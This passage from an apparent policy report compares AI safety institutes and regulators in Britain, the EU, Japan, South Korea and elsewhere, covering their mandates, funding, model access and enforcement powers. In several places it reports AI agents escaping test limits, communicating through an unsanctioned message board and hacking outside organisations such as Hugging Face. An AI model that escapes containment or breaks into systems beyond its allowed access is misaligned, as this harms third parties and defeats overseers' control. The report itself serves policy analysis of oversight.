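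Kyle's claim is wrong about bias. In 2023 the government listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things the institute should test for, but by February 2025 they were outside its focus. He may still have been right about how the staff had been spending their time, because the founding paper records only what the institute planned to do. But he had removed a subject from the institute's published remit without a vote in Parliament, while telling Parliament that its priorities had not changed.

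### AI Now's objection

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that often criticises the AI industry, was more worried about the UK institute's new military partner than about the loss of bias research. The group's chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed the prospect of the UK institute investigating the use of frontier models in defence. Khlaaf argued that such models have security weaknesses and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf warned that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and wanted the government to insulate evaluators from its partnerships with industry.

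Kyle's written statement does not answer directly. On industry it suggests the opposite, since he told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. On the day of the renaming, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Another government unit was responsible for that agreement, but the institute tests Anthropic's models.

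According to its founding paper, the institute does not certify any system as safe, so it cannot formally clear one. This partly answers the concern that its tests could be taken as endorsements. But the policy protects the institute better than the public, because a defence official who wants to buy a model can still treat a test without alarming results as approval.

### The move to the centre of government

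Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, broke up the institute's parent department, DSIT. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, argued that DSIT "was a department that made sense".

The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, lists the Cabinet Office as the AI Security Institute's new home. Two days later, the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* listed the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet instead. The difference matters little, because the new Office combines Number 10 with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The institute's current official page lists the Cabinet Office and gives a plainer mission than the original, which is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

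The move gave the institute more direct access to the prime minister. It also placed the institute's testers alongside a new AI Taskforce whose job is to spread AI through public services and promote growth. Jade Leung, the institute's vice-chair, also advises the taskforce on security, and its director, Henry de Zoete, is a former AI adviser to a prime minister.

In 2023 the government committed to continuing the founding taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed the money. On its website, the AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, promised another £120 million, nearly two years' worth of the existing budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing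 new systems and "developing technical standards to ensure risks are mitigated", but does not specify the period over which the institute will spend it.

The technology industry supported the institute. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade body techUK noted that it had asked for more funding for the institute and called it one of Britain's most credible contributions to international AI. Technology companies do not always lobby for bigger budgets for their inspectors. They may value this institute's expertise, but its inability to fine them also makes it easier to support.

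### The case for an institute without powers

The institute's staff are scientists who "are not politicians – nor should they be", Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. Voters can remove a minister who tolerates too much danger or forbids too much useful technology, but they cannot remove the institute's staff.

Keeping the two jobs apart also protects the measurements. In the invented experiment described earlier, the true uplift could plausibly have been anything from 11 to 49 percentage points. An advisory institute can simply publish that range, but a regulator with a 20-point limit has to decide whether to ban the model and then defend its decision against the developer's lawyers. Its scientists would have a reason to prefer tests that produce clear results, and to play down uncertainty once the agency had acted.

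The strongest practical reason for the institute not to regulate is probably that it depends on developers' candour. The most useful tests need an unreleased model and engineers willing to explain how they built it. The institute credits its collaborations with companies for "privileged access to their development approaches". A company's lawyers would be much less forthcoming with an agency that could use the information to fine it. The American road safety agency can both test and regulate because it can buy cars from a dealer, but an AI institute has to get unreleased models from their developers.

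AI is also advancing so quickly that a law naming a particular test would be out of date before Parliament could amend it, whereas the institute can replace the test the following week. The institute found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That is an increase from about 2.8-fold growth a year to more than fivefold.

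These arguments support keeping the scientists away from enforcement, but they don't show that there should be no enforcement at all. The governing Labour Party had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its election manifesto, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). By late 2026 the government had not introduced such a bill. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that existing expert regulators would take account of the institute's findings.

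### The Commons committee's proposal

In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to a summary of its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, by SCL, a British association for technology law, the committee praises the institute's expertise but wants to create a separate regulator with legal powers.

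It divides the work as follows:

| Who | Task under the committee's plan |
|---|---|
| Ministers | Decide what risks society should accept, and answer to Parliament for the decision |
| AI Security Institute | Provide the technical evidence |
| New regulator | Require independent checks of safety claims; pause risky training; delay or prohibit releases; suspend services |
| Developers of high-risk systems | Substantiate their safety claims, give independent evaluators meaningful access and report incidents |

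The plan keeps most of the advantages of an advisory institute. The scientists would still not set the limit or issue the order that stops a release. The new powers would apply during development as well as at release, because a model can cause harm during a developer's own testing, and nobody can recall it once thousands of people have copied its files.

LabourList's article, in which a signed-up supporter argues for banning the development of superintelligence, would instead make the institute the regulator and have it enforce the ban. This would avoid creating a second agency that competes with the institute for the few people who can test a frontier model. The committee's separate regulator would have to find its own specialists from its first day or rely on the institute's, in which case developers might soon stop seeing much difference between the two. Money can ease a staffing shortage,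 but it does not help a regulator judge whether its own evidence justifies its own orders, which a single body would have to do.

A second parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already reached a similar view in September 2026. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for a single AI regulator, with lighter duties for low-risk systems. It found that British regulators cannot test a model before its release or prevent the release, and that the institute has no statutory power to do either.

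### Why voluntary access drives the argument

The Commons committee identified ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including missing definitions of unacceptable harm, poor protection for whistleblowers and the lack of any legal power to examine a model. The lack of this power undermines the whole advisory arrangement, because the institute must obtain evidence before it can provide any.

In 2023 the leading companies pledged "priority access" for the institute's predecessor, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. Nothing obliged the companies to keep providing access. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Asked about this in Parliament, Burnham spoke of AI's risks and benefits in general, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still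 working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. Both accounts can be true. The institute had access to one leading model and apparently not to another, and in each case access depended on the developer's consent.

Voluntary access can distort the evidence as well as interrupt it. Suppose four of five developers allow testing and the fifth refuses because its safeguards are poor. The institute's published averages would then make the industry look safer than it is, even though each result was accurate.

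In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the autumn, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. He wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

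A statutory right of access would fix part of this. It could make disclosure a condition of doing business in Britain, as one technology executive suggested to ITPro. Parliament could give the institute only that right, without changing who decides on releases. But a company could hand over a model and still withhold the engineers' help that makes testing productive. A British statute also couldn't settle a conflict with the US government, which in September asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before British testers saw them, as Business Standard reported. The committee's case for compulsory access is convincing where a developer is reluctant, but much weaker where the obstacle is another government.

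### The institute's silence on foreign law

The institute's mandate contains no position on any foreign AI law. The only related passage in the founding paper is its reference to compliance tools. Kyle's 2025 statement adds the testing of foreign models, which is separate from foreign rules. The current mission to "equip governments" covers both governments that regulate strictly and those that hardly regulate.

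The institute's description of its work on its website, the government's account of the Trends Report and the published extracts from a letter the institute sent Burnham in November 2026 contain no opinion on the EU AI Act or on American law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says the Trends Report "is not intended to make policy recommendations". A settled position would be most likely to appear in these documents, but they are only a small part of the institute's output. The institute therefore appears to have no declared policy on foreign law, although a technical paper or evidence to a consultation could include a comment on some clause of the EU's rules.

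The institute's letter to Burnham comes closest to advocacy. The institute warned him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that it was highly uncertain how far this would go. It concluded that "on the current course", AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it again stressed its uncertainty. Burnham read this conclusion to MPs on 30 November, and Lynch and Corbett report it at length in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. A prime minister who wants new rules can readily use the words "on the current course" to argue for them, but the extracts do not specify what the rules should be or which country should write them.

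### Burnham's global standards and Trump's answer

The rest of the British government does have a position, but it concerns the rules Britain would like all countries to share. In September 2026 Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He offered to act as an "honest broker", citing Britain's alliance with the United States and its ties with the EU, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Mint's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* reported that he hoped to persuade other countries to adopt rules on transparency and access to models, and then to get technology companies to sign on.

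Speaking from the same platform a few hours earlier, Donald Trump had rejected international control of AI. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* quotes him as saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone with people who had warned of death from global warming. In a social media post that month, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

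Burnham now wants members of the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, when Britain chairs the group. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for the compact. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Governments must keep the technology out of the hands of bad actors while directing it towards uses such as medicine.

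Little in that list requires the worldwide regulator that Trump's phrase suggests. A country could apply all four guardrails through its own laws, and American developers could follow most of them without any law. But a compact signed by every G20 member would have to include the United States, whose government has dismissed the project. Burnham's position is also weakened because he is asking other countries for rules on transparency and model access that Britain has not passed itself.

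Under his plan, the institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, for governments to discuss. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. A draft standard on how to test a model would naturally extend its research, but one on what developers must disclose would be closer to proposing legislation, and foreign governments could reasonably read it as a British view of what their laws should contain. The Commons committee wants ministers to take responsibility for that side of the work by publishing their negotiating priorities within three months, and it warns them not to let the search for an international agreement delay safeguards in Britain.

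## The European Union: an office that tests models and enforces the law

The EU AI Office belongs to the same international network as the American and British institutes and takes part in joint tests of models. It also promotes AI in Europe and enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. In CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), Sioli called innovation policy and trust policy "two sides of the same coin" and said that three or four of the Office's six units worked on policy and on funding research and innovation.

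The Act defines the Office as a function of the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than as a separate agency, and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, according to the notes on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power over providers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office, so the people who test a model work for the institution that can fine its developer.

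### From a question to a fine

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose under the Act if its developer used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate language, images or video. The developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must also evaluate such a model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act has no numerical limit like the invented 20-point cap on attacker uplift, so the Office has to judge whether a developer has done enough.

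The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with developers as a "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. Four articles of the amended AI Act set out those powers.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

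*Article 92* lets the Office evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and for all the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model to pass them.

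The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working for developers.

Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

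*Article 101* lets the Commission fine developers that refuse a request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies below a turnover of €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to 15% of it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

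### What is in force in December 2026

All four powers have been in force since 2 August 2026. The duties they enforce began a year earlier, so for the first 12 months developers faced no fines from the Commission for ignoring them.

On 27 July, a week before the powers took effect, the EU amended the Act through a simplification package, the AI Omnibus (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The package left the four articles above unchanged, according to the Commission's edition of the Act, which labels every amended passage. The main delay was to the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. The dates below come from the Commission and from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

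| Rules | Start date | Effect of the package |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content | 2 December 2026 | Added |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | None |
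| High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Delayed by 16 months |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Delayed by 12 months |

The delay gives European standards bodies more time to finish the technical standards that support the high-risk rules.

The package also amended Article 75 to make the Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office therefore supervises OpenAI's chatbot, while a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that a German company builds on OpenAI's model. There are exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. Under the new Article 75a, the Office can carry out remote or on-site inspections for the systems it supervises.

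### A model from California, offered in Germany

The Act would apply to a company with no European office that trains a model in California, using 3 × 10^25 operations, and sells access to German businesses over the internet. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the law covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are based in the Union or in "a third country". The Commission's guidance counts online access as placing a model on the market.

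The company has used three times as many operations as the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, that deadline may well fall before training ends. The company can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests, but the extra duties apply until the Commission agrees. It must also appoint a representative in the EU before it starts selling there.

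Now suppose one of its customers, a company in Munich, uses 10^23 operations to adapt the model to answer questions about tax. That is one three-hundredth of the computation used in the original training, far below the one-third at which the guidance would treat the customer as a provider itself. The Californian company remains responsible for the model, and the German authorities supervise the Munich company.

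If the Office finds a serious danger, the Commission can have the model withdrawn from the EU, but people elsewhere can go on using it. Fines, however, depend on worldwide sales. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and European sales of €1 billion could owe up to €300 million, or 30% of its EU sales. This reach beyond the EU is one reason for American pressure on the Act.

The law is less clear about unreleased models. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's view that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around a product's arrival on the market, and that there is no consensus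 on how the Office's powers apply before then. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

Only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act allows, but the Commission's reading is plausible for duties such as assessing risks, since developers must notify it of the most advanced models while still developing them. The power to withdraw a model is much less useful here, because a company can keep testing a model it has never sold. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could instead cut off a model's internet access until its developer fixed the problem.

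### The code of practice

The Act leaves a lot of detail to a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Seventeen independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and the Commission and member states then endorsed it. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

More than 25 companies signed the code within weeks, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act. Sioli compared the code to a checklist and said the Office would have to ask non-signatories more questions. Signing can also lower a fine, because the Commission must consider a company's commitments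 under the code when setting one.

The safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models. Exceptions apply in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator without success. A national institute could do this work if a developer invited it. The developer chooses the evaluator under the code, whereas the Commission chooses under Article 92.

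The Office also asked about external evaluation in its first formal requests for information, sent in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

### The case for testing and enforcing in one body

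The Office's legal powers help it get access to models. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the British institute in September 2026, but a developer that refuses the Commission access risks a fine of 3% of its turnover. In the EU, an evaluation that raises serious concern is also sufficient legal ground for requiring the developer to reduce the risk. The US centre, by contrast, had little say when its government blocked two of Anthropic's models.

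An enforcer that runs its own tests is also harder to mislead. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments for examining advanced models so that it need not rely only on what developers report. Sioli instead made an economic argument for the rules, saying that businesses and citizens will use AI only if they trust it, and that the rules are therefore "an integral component of our innovation policy".

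The Office needs enough skilled staff to use its powers, such as the right to inspect a model's weights. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The British institute, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

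### Will developers still talk?

The main objection is that developers will be less candid with an agency that can fine them. The evidence so far is inconclusive. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. The Commission later acknowledged that the company had failed to send the report the Act requires. But in July, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about other hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

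Both cases date from before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines under these rules, so the missing report is not evidence that fear of fines keeps developers quiet. If anything, it shows that developers can easily neglect a duty that carries no penalty.

The tone has changed since then. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office, describes the Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative". Mätzler adds that the August letters were not so simple, although they were headed "Simple request for information". A company that receives such a letter will probably have lawyers check every sentence of the reply.

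The law lets the Office compel answers to its questions, but it is much less effective at getting engineers to mention weaknesses nobody has asked about. The Office's confidential whistleblower channel may help, but whistleblowers usually come forward after something has gone wrong.

The objection is strongest for developers that would have cooperated anyway, since they are the ones who volunteer such things. A reluctant developer would volunteer little in any case, so the power to demand access is a clear gain. As competition gives companies more reason to withhold early access, the number of reluctant developers seems likely to grow, which favours the European arrangement.

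### Promoting AI and policing it

The other objection is that one body cannot both promote an industry and police it. The Office helps set up publicly funded computing centres, called AI factories, where European companies can train models. Suppose a start-up trains a model at one of them, and the Office's testers then find that the model gives attackers dangerous help. Withdrawing it would protect the public but embarrass the Office's own programme.

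Sioli's argument about trust does not fully answer this. Strict rules may well help the European AI industry as a whole, but an official would still find it hard to shut down the industry's most promising product. American developers may suspect that the Office will be stricter with them than with their European rivals.

The right to be heard and the Court's power over fines protect a developer from unfair treatment. They offer less protection against leniency, because there is no fine to review if the Commission never opens a case. The Commission also manages the EU's trade relations, and could find it inconvenient to fine a large American company during a dispute with Washington. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office needs stronger political support from the Commission, and more resources and specialists, to act at once.

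### France's INESIA

France also has a national institute, the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA), which the government announced in January 2025. It brings together existing state bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria, without forming a new legal entity.

INESIA has no enforcement powers, and France could not give it any over providers of general-purpose models, because Article 88 gives those powers exclusively to the Commission. The Commission therefore enforces the rules for Mistral's models, even though the company is based in Paris.

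A French finding could still lead to enforcement. INESIA could take it to the French authorities that supervise AI products, and they could ask the Commission to use its powers. If the finding concerned a chatbot or another system that the Office supervises, the Office would have four months to tell the French authorities whether it would act. INESIA can therefore leave enforcement to others, much as the British institute does, but the EU, unlike Britain, already has a regulator with the necessary powers.

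### Does the Office take a position on foreign AI laws?

Under the Commission decision that set it up in January 2024, the Office is to promote the EU's approach to trustworthy AI internationally. Its mandate does not include opposing other countries' AI laws. This is closer to Raimondo's 2024 plan to shape AI rules with allies than to Lutnick's instruction to guard against foreign regulation.

In the CSIS interview, Sioli avoided judging particular foreign laws, including China's. She said the American and European action plans on AI had many similarities, and that differences between allies were "perfectly normal". She was a little sharper about China's proposals for global AI governance. She welcomed them as a basis for dialogue, but said that responsible AI also meant protecting personal data and respecting copyright, and that raising these subjects might be "uncomfortable maybe for certain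 parts of the world".

The Office's influence abroad comes mostly from the size of the European market, because developers often build one product that meets the rules of the strictest large market. Scholars call this the "Brussels effect". It doesn't require foreign parliaments to change their laws or the Office to comment on them.

The effect is stronger for some duties than for others. If a developer retrains a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, users in California will probably get the safer version too. Anyone can read a published summary of training data, including an American author who wants to know whether a company used their books. But a developer can add a label only for European users, or release a model in the EU several months late.

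## Asia, Canada and Australia: institutes that work between different national rules

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia and India have AI safety institutes but few of the companies that train frontier models. Their citizens mostly use models that foreign developers built with other countries' laws in mind, and none of the six governments can count on companies applying its rules worldwide, as happens with some EU rules (the "Brussels effect"). Several have focused on making national rules compatible and assigned the technical work to their institutes.

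| Institute | Host | Start | Basis of the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Innovation Platform Agency | February 2024 | Government decision; the AI law of 2025 does not name the institute |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 | Named in the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | May 2024, in a centre founded in 2022 | Government designation |
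| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department | November 2024 | Government programme |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Announced January 2025 | Government programme |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025 | Ministerial announcement |

### Japan's institute

Twelve ministries and agencies and five research or technology organisations participate in Japan's institute, according to the overview it published in July (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The Cabinet Office leads the council that reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under the institute's director handles projects. The secretariat is in IPA, a public technology agency. IPA recently changed its English name from Information-technology Promotion Agency to Innovation Platform Agency, so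 older documents seem to name a different host.

Japan's AISI supports the government by studying AI safety, evaluation methods and standards. It also acts as a hub for Japanese companies and researchers, and works with foreign institutes towards an international consensus. The Cabinet Office paper *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026) describes it as a public third-party body that examines AI from an expert, neutral standpoint.

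Until recently the Japan AI Safety Institute mostly wrote guides for others to use. In September 2025 it released a free evaluation tool, with source code and test data, so that companies could apply the guides without starting from scratch. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) sets the more ambitious goal of building its own evaluation capability and using it to study the misuse of frontier models. Although the institute had signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, the report still describes joint testing with companies, as practiced in Britain and the United States, as something Japan needs to explore.

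According to the report, the institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. It calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules on handling information, and it admits that this makes a quick response difficult. Civil service pay also makes it hard to hire specialists. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has told ministers to aim for 200 staff, "as in Britain", according to a Cabinet Office paper, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*. A subcommittee of the governing party proposed 60 as a first step, with every ministry sending someone and salaries above the civil service scale. In July the cabinet approved a revised national AI plan that calls for expanding the institute substantially, with help from foreign agencies and developers. Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* links the early revision to rapid innovation, including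 Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos.

### A law without penalties

Japan's AI law mainly promotes AI. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), does not mention the institute. Under Article 16, the national government collects information on AI, analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights, and then gives guidance and advice. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures, but the Act contains no penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* connects this design to "agile governance", the Japanese government's view that rigid rules written in advance soon become obsolete in a fast-moving field and may hold back innovation.

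The law gives the institute no power over companies, though the institute has promised technical support for Article 16 investigations into matters such as deepfakes and copyright infringement. The law also directs the government to write guidelines in line with international norms (Article 13) and to take an active part in forming those norms (Article 17). A supplementary provision requires the government to consider international trends when it reviews the law.

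That review is now under way and may end the reliance on goodwill. A working group of seven, led by the University of Tokyo law professor George Shishido, first met on 28 October 2026. Some members thought the law should now compel certain disclosures. They also doubted whether Article 16 lets the government ask for reports when harm is feared but has not occurred, because the article is written for infringements that have already happened, according to 日本時事新聞's report on the group's early meetings.

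The group's outline of 18 November gives a more concrete reason. Some companies, which it does not name, had refused to cooperate with government investigations under Article 16. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) lists five things the group wants in the law: a duty to take safety measures, a duty to report, government powers to recommend and order changes, penalties, and a larger role for the institute. The duties would cover only providers of powerful AI that could be used for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly.

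Japan's proposed penalties would apply only when a provider defies a government order or a demand for information. If a provider's chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, for example, the government would first recommend a correction, then issue an order if the provider ignored the recommendation without a valid reason. The newspaper Nikkei put the maximum penalty at 100 million yen (about $627,000), but the draft that a government panel presented on 27 November contains no figure, as Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) reports. Nikkei's figure is roughly a thousandth of what the European Commission could demand from a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

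The institute might carry out the technical investigations. The draft leaves open whether officials should be able to inspect a company's premises. If parliament passes something like it in 2027, Japan's arrangement would resemble the one British MPs have proposed, with the institute supplying evidence and another part of the state giving the orders. This would still be a real change for the institute, because its staff would be working for the enforcer.

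The new duties would reach foreign providers. They would apply to any service that was powerful enough and had enough users in Japan to pose a risk, although the draft gives no number of users. Jiji Press, as relayed by Infobae, thought ChatGPT and Claude were among the targets. Members of the working group had warned that if Japan could not enforce its rules abroad, the burden would fall on Japanese companies alone.

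### Japan's stance on foreign law

The institute's three tasks and its description as a neutral body include no position on other countries' laws. In its publications, the institute comes closest to the subject when it discusses European standards. Its staff met the chair and vice-chair of the European committee writing the technical standards for the AI Act and discussed the drafts' progress. With Kyoto University, it studied how the Act and its standards work together, as an example of how testing can show that a law is functioning. Through these activities the institute seeks to understand a foreign law, and the status report contains no judgement on whether that law is good.

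The rest of the Japanese government has gone further and treats foreign rules as models to borrow from. The working group's outline cites the EU's and California's laws as part of its case for legislating in Japan. On the deadline for reporting incidents, the later draft refers to the 15 days that California usually allows and the 72 hours in laws due to take effect in New York and Illinois. This falls well short of endorsement, since the outline also rejects a general law on all AI risks and calls it inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such.

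### South Korea: in the statute, without the powers

The South Korean institute is part of a government-funded laboratory and, unlike its Japanese counterpart, is provided for in statute. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute. Under the Act, the institute defines and analyses risks, studies policy, develops evaluation methods, researches safety technology and standards, and cooperates with foreign bodies. It also supports the Act's safety provisions for the most powerful systems.

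That part applies to systems whose training took at least 10^26 operations and that meet further criteria set by the minister. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the minister. The minister can demand documents, send officials to inspect a company's premises, and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company that defies such an order can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

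The powers in the act therefore belong to the minister. The institute can help decide what counts as a proper risk assessment, and the minister's officials would probably turn to it if they doubted a company's figures, but it cannot demand the figures itself. Being named in the statute still has some value, because a South Korean minister could not remove evaluation methods from the institute's list of tasks by press release, which is how Lutnick rewrote the American list in 2025.

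A fine of $20,000 is too small to matter to a frontier developer. The order that precedes it matters more, because a large company will seldom want to defy a government in public. Under both the Korean act and the Japanese draft, a company that neglects its safety measures receives an order before it is fined. The Korean act is stricter in that it allows fines without a prior order for certain other failures, such as not telling users that they are dealing with AI.

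The act covers conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users, and it requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative in the country. This reach exposes the act to American trade complaints. The institute's statutory tasks do not include taking a position on foreign AI laws, and no statement by the institute for or against another country's AI law was found. Its foreign work is technical. In October 2026, the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint workshop, with about 30 researchers and engineers, where the Korean side presented its policy research and model evaluations, according to 日本時事新聞's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (2026).

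### Singapore, Canada, Australia and India

Singapore gives its institute, a centre at Nanyang Technological University, about S$10 million a year. The centre works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency behind Singapore's voluntary AI frameworks. A university centre is better suited to research than to giving orders, which fits a country with no general AI law for it to enforce. Singapore instead serves as a meeting place, running an international challenge in which teams try to break models' safeguards. The Japanese institute brought private security companies to the January 2026 round.

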